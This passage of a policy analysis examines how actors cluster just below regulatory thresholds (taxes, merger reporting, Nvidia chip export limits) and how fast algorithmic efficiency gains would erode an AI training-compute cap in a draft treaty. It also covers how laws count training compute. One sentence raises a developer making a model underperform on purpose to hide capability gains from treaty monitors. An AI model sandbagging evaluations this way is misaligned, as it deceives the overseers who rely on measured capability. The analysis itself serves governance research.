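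They sort incomes into bins 100 rupees wide and set aside the bins near each threshold, where people may have adjusted what they earned or reported. Then they fit a smooth curve to the remaining bins and extend it across the gap. In an invented example, the curve predicts 100 people in each bin near a threshold, but the last bin below it holds 170 and the first bin above it holds 45. The lower bin has 70 more people than predicted and the upper bin has 55 fewer, which suggests that people moved from above the threshold to below it.

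Taxpayers can cluster at a tax threshold simply because they round their incomes. Almost 60 percent of self-employed Pakistani taxpayers reported their income in whole thousands, and the tax thresholds were also round numbers. Kleven and Waseem analysed taxpayers who reported non-round incomes separately. For the full population, they used the clustering at round numbers that were not thresholds, such as 250,000 rupees, to estimate how much of the clustering at each threshold came from rounding.

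### Changes in a rate and jumps in the bill

At what economists call a kink, only the tax rate on additional income changes. Someone who earns a dollar more than the limit of a US tax bracket pays the higher rate on that dollar alone. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for bunching at the kinks in the American income tax and found it at only two. One was the point where people start to owe tax, where the rate rose from 0 to 15 percent according to Saez's 1999 working paper. The other was the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, where only the self-employed bunched. A simple model of tax evasion can account for this second case, since the self-employed report their own income while employers report their workers' wages.

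A notch is a threshold above which a higher tax rate applies to all of a person's income. A self-employed Pakistani whose income passed 300,000 rupees owed another 2.5 percent of their whole income, so one extra rupee of income added about 7,500 rupees in tax. Anyone earning up to about 8,000 rupees over the threshold would have taken home more by earning only 300,000. Among the self-employed with non-round incomes, the surplus of taxpayers just below the notches was mostly between 16 and 44 times the height of the smooth curve expected without the notches.

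Even so, between 50 and 80 percent of the self-employed who would have gained by moving below a notch stayed above it, as did about 90 percent of the wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to inattention and poor understanding of the tax. People who had filed returns before were less likely to make this mistake.

Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* describes a Pakistani rule that made most companies pay 35 percent of their profit or 0.5 percent of their turnover, whichever was higher. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43 percent of turnover. Companies with lower margins paid the turnover tax, so they gained nothing by exaggerating their costs further, and many reported margins very close to 1.43 percent. The cluster disappeared when the government removed the turnover tax in 2008. The government restored the tax at 0.5 percent in 2009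 and doubled it to 1 percent in 2010, and the cluster then moved to 2.86 percent. It is hard to explain that move by anything but the tax. Waseem attributes most of the clustering to changes in evasion rather than in the companies' actual business. The clustering was stronger among small companies.

A compute cap would be an extreme notch, since it forbids everything above the line. Developers who wanted larger runs and expected enforcement would have a strong reason to stop just below it. A reporting threshold is a much smaller notch, because developers who cross it only take on extra duties. Where developers report their own compute, as they do under today's rules, bunching in the declared figures could mean that they trained smaller models or that they filed false declarations.

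### Mergers too small to report

American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a merger if the deal is large enough. The authorities may challenge smaller deals too, but often never hear of them. In 2001 an amendment raised the main threshold from $10 million to $50 million (American Economic Association, *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws*, 2019). Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) used this sudden change to study what companies do when the authorities are unlikely to examine their mergers.

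He compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required notice. Within each group, he also compared mergers between competitors, which are the ones authorities mainly object to, with all other mergers. A general boom in mergers would have shown up in the other groups too.

Notifications fell by 70 percent, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply among those deals, by 324 a year according to the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018). The average company bought in such a deal had annual revenue of about $15.4 million, so the companies bought in ten years of these extra mergers had combined annual revenue of about $50 billion. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies' response to weaker scrutiny.

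Companies also became more secretive. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann finds that about 60 percent of deals between 1994 and 2011 had no published price, and that the number of such deals grew by nearly 50 percent relative to other deals after the amendment. He recovered some of the missing prices from annual accounts. For example, if a company spent $60 million on two purchases and announced a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the hidden prices were between about $10 million and $100 million, and most of these deals would have required notice under the original threshold.

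The amendment changed only which mergers companies had to report, not which were legal. The comparable threshold in the draft compute treaty is therefore the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations, not the cap. If the parties raised the reporting threshold, developers might do more of what inspectors would have objected to, such as training with techniques not on the approved list.

Economists have found it harder to tell whether companies trim their deals to fit under the threshold, which the Act explicitly forbids. Wollmann points out that companies like round prices. He counts 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only 7 in a $100,000 band just below and 9 in a similar band just above. Since 2005, however, the threshold has risen with national income and has seldom been a round number. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, find 28 to 45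 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold.

Companies apparently still manipulate deals to stay below the threshold, even though the law bans this and the risk of investigation they avoid is modest. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) reports that the authorities investigated about 8.4 percent of deals just above the threshold in 2020.

More mergers between competitors do not necessarily cause more harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts Wollmann's design but objects that it does not show any effect on competition. Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis partly addresses this objection. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt mergers between dialysis providers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse. Reporting every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have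 brought benefits of roughly $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. This evidence covers one industry with local markets, where small mergers can easily create a monopoly.

In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the five largest technology companies to list their acquisitions of the previous decade. Many of the deals they had not reported at the time would have crossed the merger-reporting threshold if it had counted debt and deferred payments to the sellers, so the companies did not have to change those deals to stay below it.

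### Chips designed around export limits

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips. Large training runs need fast links because thousands of chips must share their results.

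Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but links that ran at 400. It later offered the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links cut from 900 to 400. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because its links were slow enough. Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*.

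Slower links make large training runs less efficient, but good engineers can recover much of the loss. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about three times the compute that the draft treaty would allow.

#### The change of metric in October 2023

The government revised its limits a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the revision dropped link speed, the measure Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) sets out the new test. A chip needs a licence if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if that figure is at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

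Officials said the density limit would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. The A800's density, about 6.0, exceeds that limit. But its total performance score was already 4,992, so dropping the link-speed condition alone would have covered it.

The density limit addresses another workaround, which is combining many small chips to match a large one. If a manufacturer divided the A100's design into three smaller chips, each would score only 1,664 but would still need a licence because its density would remain 6.0. Four smaller chips would score 1,248 each and would not need a licence, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

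The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, also required exporters to notify it before selling certain chips just below the main limits. According to Mondaq, this lower band covers some chips with total performance of 2,400 up to 4,800. It also covers those with total performance of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Notification gives officials a chance to examine a threshold-hugging product before it ships.

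Nvidia then designed three chips that stayed below the lower band as well.

| Chip | Nearest limit | Chip's value | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Link speed of 600 GB/s (2022) | 400 | 33 percent |
| H20 | Total performance of 2,400 (2023) | 2,368 | 1.3 percent |
| L20 | Performance density of 3.2 (2023) | 3.14 | 2 percent |
| L2 | Total performance of 1,600 (2023) | 1,544 | 3.5 percent |

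#### The H20 and the later limits

The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. But its link speed, which the government no longer counted, is the full 900 gigabytes per second, and its memory is faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. When a trained model answers users, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 was far better at this work than its score suggested.

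In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. According to press reports that August, another Nvidia chip for China, the RTX 6000D, had a memory speed of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the new limit of 1,400.

By then the US government had begun to relax its policy. It agreed to license the H20 in the summer of 2025, and in August Nvidia accepted its demand for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of chips with total performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

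AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, close to the limit, but AMD launched it in 2024, before the limit existed. Officials more likely set the limit based on chips already on the market. A product is a case of threshold-hugging only if the limit came first.

The timing is clearer for Nvidia's chips for China. The company released the A800 within weeks of the first limits, and the government took a year to restrict it. After that 2023 revision, the government took another 18 months to require a licence for the H20. Each revision covered the design that had exploited the previous rule, and Nvidia then kept or improved the features that the new rule did not measure.

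### AI developers near 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

No one seems to have published a bunching study of AI developers. The most useful public list is Epoch AI's, which has 33 models up to about mid-2025 that Epoch estimates were trained with at least 10^25 operations, the European threshold. Six of them, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. If developers had been avoiding the threshold, models should have been missing from this range.

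The European duties for such models began only in August 2025, after nearly all the models listed had been released, so their developers had little reason to stay below the threshold. The list can give a rough picture of how developers behaved before the rule took effect. A study of the rule's effect would need models that developers planned later.

There are even fewer data for 10^26, the Californian threshold. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it. The mid-2025 list adds only Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is marked as speculative. The highest estimate below the threshold on that list is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5. Nobody can fit a reliable curve to so few models. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a test may become possible.

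#### Why errors in the estimates hide bunching

More models will not help much if estimates of their training compute remain so uncertain. Epoch AI rates only 9 of its 33 entries as high-precision. For many of the others, developers disclosed too little, so Epoch inferred compute from scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

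Suppose 20 developers deliberately stop at 90 percent of the European threshold, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that average size. About 9 of the 20 models would appear to be above the threshold. Only about 2 would appear between 80 and 100 percent of it, where someone looking for bunching would expect to find all 20. Kleven and Waseem make the same point about income surveys, which usually contain too much error to reveal bunching, so economists use tax records instead.

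Judgement calls can also move a model across the threshold. Inflection AI said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25, the figure the company had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 performed better and Epoch AI assumed it had used at least as much compute. The assumption is reasonable for a list of large models, but it removes a case from just below the threshold.

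Coverage also differs above and below the threshold. Epoch AI was searching for models above 10^25 and did not try to count everything just under it, though it lists 22 more models that it believes fall below but cannot rule out. *Data on AI Models* explains that Epoch AI's database depends on what companies make public. A developer staying just under a threshold could choose not to disclose its compute, much as companies withheld the prices of exempt mergers.

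A regulator could do the test properly if it had accurate figures for models on both sides of the threshold, but rules that require declarations only above the threshold do not provide figures for models below it. Until such figures exist, the public data are consistent with anything from no threshold-hugging to a good deal of it.

### What carries over from firms to states

Much of this evidence would apply fairly directly to a compute treaty, because governments would have to enforce the cap on companies through their own laws. Each company would face a fixed number, possible fines and a court, as merging companies do now. Many runs would likely fall just below the cap. Reluctance to adjust would probably be rarer than Kleven and Waseem found among taxpayers, since a developer planning a million-dollar run will know where the limit is. Nvidia, with skilled engineers and a large market at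 stake, came within a few percent of the 2023 limits.

Unlike a taxpayer, a government helps write the rules it must follow, and can bargain over a treaty's threshold, definitions and penalties. Once the treaty is in force, no court can reliably compel it to comply. Taxpayers stop below a threshold because crossing it is expensive, but a government that expects no serious response has no such reason to stop. It may instead exceed the limit while declaring a legal figure, as Japan did with its cruisers. The absence of bunching in states' actual compute could therefore mean that they do not want larger runs, or that they do not fear the penalty.

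A government also decides how closely to watch its own companies. The merger data suggest that weaker scrutiny can change conduct considerably even if the substantive law stays the same. A state could keep the cap in law, cut its inspectors' budget and blame any violation that came to light on the company alone. Foreign inspectors would make this harder, but only at the facilities they could visit.

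The United States wrote the chip limits alone, so it could change the metric in October 2023 without China's consent. Under the draft treaty, either country could veto a lasting change to a threshold. If the 2023 revision had needed China's consent, Nvidia could probably have gone on selling the A800 and H800 there.

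## Measurements of capability gains at fixed compute

How long a compute cap stays useful depends on how fast better methods and data raise capability at the same compute. Recent central estimates of how much the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year range from about 2-fold to 60-fold, and some have error ranges wider than that whole span.

### How researchers estimate efficiency

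Researchers infer efficiency from the release dates, training compute and test scores of many models. The simplest method is to pick a score and track the least compute used to reach it so far. If the first model to score 60 percent on a test was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, and a year later another model reaches that score with 2 × 10^24, efficiency at that score has risen fourfold.

The other method fits an equation to many models at once:

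capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from a proportional increase in compute, and b measures the quality of methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the equation. Tests soon become too easy to tell new models apart, so they first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on it, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share data and methods and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models:

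e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed fell about sixfold a year. This result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold because its k is smaller, which means more of the progress came from methods. Including statistical error, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

Ho and colleagues also calculate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed. The best models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year. On these central estimates, capability would still improve at more than half its recent pace under a cap that froze compute.

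Before this, the usual figure was 3-fold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That study covered 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the study's authors, concedes a serious objection. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

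### Catching up with existing models

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, also co-wrote the draft treaty. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages ten tests, then measured how fast the compute needed to reach each of twelve score levels fell. The median was a 16-fold reduction per year. An average using weights he chose himself was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

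The estimates vary widely by capability level, from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. At the level with the most extreme estimate, xAI's Grok 3 came first, using an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less. The field's methods had not improved that much in a week, although the trend line stays steep even without Grok 3. Scher expects about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

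A critic replied that newer models do better partly because developers train them with the tests in mind and some tests leak into the training data. The critic also thought threefold was too low, and predicted a roughly thirteenfold fall in one year for one score.

Scher measured catch-up, meaning how fast others can reproduce an ability that some model already has. This is usually easier than advancing the frontier, because the leader has shown that the goal is reachable and its model can help train the next ones. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is well below the training compute of the largest existing models, so developers under it would spend the first years catching up with models from before the treaty. The higher rates may apply to them during that period, but may no longer apply once there are no more capable models to follow.

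Catch-up has already brought some strong models below the proposed cap. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute. Scher calculates that training it took around 7.8 × 10^23 operations, which the draft treaty would permit.

### Newer estimates

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, the skill of individual developers and the peculiarities of single models. Shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the first and last groups of models.

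Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. Smaller models depended more on methods. The least compute a major developer used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 operations to 2.5 × 10^21. Under the draft treaty, a run of the larger size would need approval, but one of the smaller size would not even have to be declared.

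Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found much less change. They used several thousand models to estimate the highest score that developers could reach on six tests with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the tests, the maximums estimated from older models still fit newer ones well. In maths, the maximum kept rising. If this pattern holds more widely, a fixed compute cap would contain some abilities far better than others.

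The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates gains of 2-fold to 6-fold a year. In its review, Epoch AI guesses about 10-fold (likely range 2 to 50) once post-training is included, and calls the evidence shoddy. No single figure is very reliable, but almost all the estimates are high enough to change what a cap permits within a couple of years.

### A cap of 10^24 after two years

Suppose the parties adopt the draft treaty's cap and leave it unchanged for two years. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap will then have an effective compute of g² × 10^24. To keep effective compute at its original level, the parties would have to lower the cap to 10^24 ÷ g².

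| Gain per year | Effective compute after two years | Cap needed to hold it constant | Time for a run at that cap on 16 H100s | Years until a run of 10^22 matches an original run of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times the original | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 256 times | 3.9 × 10^21 | 3 days | 1.7 |

The draft lets anyone keep at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If training efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the cap needed after two years is below the reporting threshold of 10^22, so the parties would have to lower that threshold too and inspect much smaller clusters. At Epoch AI's guess of 10-fold a year, the cap would equal the reporting threshold after two years.

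Unlike a state using salami tactics to exceed a limit little by little, a university group that publishes a better training method may have no rival in mind. The method raises effective compute for every country that uses it. If the treaty limits only compute, nobody has broken it, so there is nothing to punish. The parties can only restrict such research beforehand or change the rules afterward.

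### Where the gains come from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual improvements behind the 2024 study's estimate, which implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular changes and compared the compute each version needed. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7-fold, so combining published claims about single techniques exaggerates the total.

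Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes that help more at larger scale. These are the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, these two changes account for about a 1,300-fold gain and everything else for 2.6-fold. The total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments used less than 10^18 operations and the runs of 2023 used about 10^22.

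Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. In a comparison they cite, most web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the makers of one dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Epoch AI suspects that better data explain most of the recent progress, but nobody has measured the gain directly. The inference is plausible because developers spend billions of dollars on data and have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and material written by other models.

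Gains from post-training are even harder to measure because companies rarely publish the compute they use for it. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of 3-fold a year without explaining it. Mertens and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Differences in fine-tuning may explain this gap, but so may specialisation or luck.

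Distillation can produce a model with much less compute if one doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. Scher included them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones unless something stops them. He notes that Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models.

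Under a cap, the obvious teachers for distillation would be the dozens of existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Whether a teacher's compute counts towards the student's total depends on the legal text. Distillation mainly helps a small model approach its teacher, so the gains should shrink once developers have caught up with the old models.

Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the first of these reasoning models performed as if they had received about ten times as much pre-training compute. Every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Part of the gain comes from extra computation when the models are used. Qwen3-30B-A3B took less compute to train than its predecessor but takes more to run, because it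 writes many more tokens per answer.

A cap on training does not count the computation a model uses after training, so a developer could leave training unchanged and let its model run longer on each problem. Barnett observes that very long reasoning might need large clusters, which the treaty would already monitor. The treaty would still have to give inspectors a reason to object to what those clusters were doing.

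### Whether the same rates would hold under a cap

All these estimates come from years in which companies competed openly and the largest training runs kept growing. If some methods work better at larger scale, part of the measured progress came from using more compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the required performance rose. A developer that moves from 10^22 to 10^25 operations gains more of this advantage without inventing anything, while one held at 10^24 gets only the advantage available at that size.

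*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, a binding cap on compute would stop progress altogether. Nobody claims that this version is accurate, but it shows how misleading it could be to assume a constant yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

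A cap might also slow discovery. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports, after reviewing past advances and running some small tests, that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This partly conflicts with *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which is more pessimistic about caps based on a count of past innovations that would have fitted under one. If a few large innovations produced most of the gains, the count is a poor guide to what a cap would have prevented.

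However, Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Companies that could not train larger models would also have more reason to look for methods that work well on small ones. A cap probably still slows progress, but the existing data are not enough to estimate by how much.

### AI systems that do research

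Automated research could raise the rate again. The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models, and if those models could do AI research, a company could run thousands of copies as researchers without doing any prohibited training.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models this feedback with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. AI systems must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit progress. They must also do more research per unit of compute, or there will be too little compute for each task. Progress keeps accelerating only if a doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both capability and efficiency.

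Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The dividing line is a return of 1, and both error ranges extend well below it. Progress accelerated by itself in 49 percent of his simulations. It never did so in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest gains.

Tadepalli makes clear that the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. A cap would restrict compute for training and possibly for experiments, so the 49 percent is not a forecast for a world with a treaty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such an acceleration is possible, limits on hardware would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Epoch AI thinks shortages of compute would probably prevent the most dramatic versions.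 Even a modest acceleration would matter, since growth of 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold would leave effective compute four times higher after two years.

### A cap that falls on a schedule

The treaty could divide the cap by a fixed number every year. Inspectors would still count operations and would not need to measure capability. Under the draft treaty, the American and Chinese vetoes mean that disagreement leaves the cap where it is, but with a schedule, disagreement would let the cap fall.

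But the parties have to choose in advance how fast the cap will fall, and the estimates offer little guidance. If the cap falls 3-fold a year while efficiency rises 6-fold, the effective compute it allows doubles every year and grows eightfold in three years. If the cap falls 6-fold while efficiency rises 3-fold, allowed effective compute halves every year, and the treaty soon forbids models weaker than those it allowed at the start.

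Even lowering the compute limit at the right average rate would not cover sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at the historical rate. Developers would also have a reason to train as much as they could just before each reduction, and they would keep the resulting models. Each reduction also makes prohibited runs harder to detect.

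### Periodic revision

The parties could measure the rate instead of guessing it, and adjust the cap, say once a year. The treaty's technical body would need compute figures and test scores for many models. It would have better data than today's researchers, because developers would have to declare every run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and inspectors could check the totals. This would require a permanent testing staff and more disclosure than companies are used to.

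The body would also have to choose a single reference method for measuring gains. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large transformers gains 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with a standard transformer. Without a set reference, two governments could each pick the comparison that suited them and correctly report different gains.

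Revisions to a compute cap always lag behind efficiency gains. If efficiency rises 6-fold a year and the parties revise the cap annually, effective compute grows 6-fold between revisions. To keep it below a chosen level throughout, they would have to set each new cap at a sixth of the compute that level would allow at current efficiency. More frequent revisions would rely on noisier data. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but they also falsely detected a change 38 percent of the time when the pace had stayed the same.

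A developer with a better method could keep it out of declared runs, or let a model do badly on purpose, so that the measured rate of capability gains looked low. Its government might suspect this and say nothing. The other side could only argue about the statistics, whereas a four percent excess would be a violation it could point to.

### A list of approved methods

The draft treaty tries to keep efficiency constant by limiting monitored runs to methods that existed before it took effect. Inspectors would read the training code and look for anything new. This restriction also helps enforce the limits on research, since a novel technique would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research.

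To get a private technique onto the list, a developer would have to reveal it to inspectors, some of them from a rival country. Harmless improvements, including ones that made models safer, would also stay off the list until officials approved them.

A freeze on new methods would not stop models from improving at fixed compute. The 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within single companies suggests that many developers could improve a lot by applying known techniques as well as they are already applied in the best models. Developers can also run exactly the same code on better-chosen text. Inspectors would therefore need rules for datasets as well as for algorithms, and it is much harder to say what counts as a new method of choosing text.

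MIRI acknowledges that leaving runs below 10^22 operations unchecked is a second gamble, a bet that no illicit improvement will make a superintelligence possible with so little compute.

### Limits on research

The remaining option is to stop people discovering better methods. Governments would have to know who the capable researchers are and what they are working on. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would apply to academics as well as companies, and officials would have to distinguish general advances from permitted work on things such as self-driving cars.

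Metering computer use would catch very little of this research. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^18 operations in about a minute, which is more than Gundlach and colleagues used for any single experiment. If the most valuable methods produce gains only at large scale, researchers working in secret would struggle to identify them without a run that inspectors might notice. But if good data or many small improvements matter more, they could make progress on equipment that the treaty lets anyone own.

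Barnett lists other ways the limits could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments could run classified programmes that no foreign inspector may visit. A large secret programme would probably have to recruit well-known people, and others might notice when they stopped working publicly. There would be no such clue if AI systems could do the research. Inspectors would then have to examine how existing models were being used, although the draft treaty was designed to leave that use largely unrestricted.

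## Laws and draft treaties on what counts towards the total

Limits on research would be hard to verify, so a treaty would still depend heavily on its count of operations, and drafters have to decide which operations go into that count. Suppose a developer under the draft treaty makes a model in four stages. An existing model writes synthetic data (training text produced by a machine), which takes 2 × 10^23 operations. The developer then pre-trains a new model with 9 × 10^23 operations and refines it in two rounds of post-training, at 6 × 10^22 each:

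(2 + 9 + 0.6 + 0.6) × 10^23 = 1.22 × 10^24 FLOP

The sum is 22 percent over the cap of 10^24, but each stage is legal. Pre-training stays under the cap, each round of post-training stays under the separate limit of 10^23, and writing text does not count as training.

### Four texts and their counting rules

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It excludes generating data, which changes no parameters. Under their draft, the total is the higher of the plain number of operations and their equivalent in a 16-bit number format, so a developer cannot lower the count by using less precise numbers.

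Neither the definitions nor the article on training requires inspectors to add up the runs behind one model. The limit on post-training partly makes up for this. A developer cannot stop at 9 × 10^23, call the run finished and resume with another 9 × 10^23, because the continuation would be post-training and subject to the lower limit. But the draft does not limit the number of rounds of post-training, and ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 would add the same 9 × 10^23.

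Inspectors would still see most of this, because every run above 10^22 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the developer has to show its training code and data. Either country's inspectors could refuse the last round in the example, but they would be using their discretion, and the developer's government could reply that the round was within the limits. A clause requiring inspectors to add the stages together would give them a rule to cite.

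The EU AI Act adds the stages of training together, because its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who must comply. A provider, the company that supplies a model, has to count pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it.

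California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, counts the compute used for the original training and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York has copied this wording almost exactly, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Post-training can therefore push a model over the threshold of 10^26 operations even if pre-training did not. The list does not include generating training data.

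New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many summaries of it are out of date. The version the governor signed in December 2025, described in A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its answers) if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed that clause, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own compute total exceeds 10^26 operations. The final text, on the New York State Senate's website, also covers developers who have started a training run and intend to exceed the threshold, so their duties begin before the total is reached.

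The example model is far too small to reach the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, but one can apply the same counting rules to the draft treaty's cap.

| Counting rule | What it adds together | Count for the example | Against a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Nothing, since each run stands alone | 9 × 10^23 for the largest run | Legal |
| SB 53 and RAISE as amended | Original training and later modifications | 1.02 × 10^24 | 2 percent over |
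| EU guidelines | Original training, later modifications and synthetic data | 1.22 × 10^24 | 22 percent over |

The European rule is looser when a second company does the later work. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If another company did both rounds of post-training in the example, it would use 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or 13 percent of the pre-training compute, and would have none of a provider's duties.

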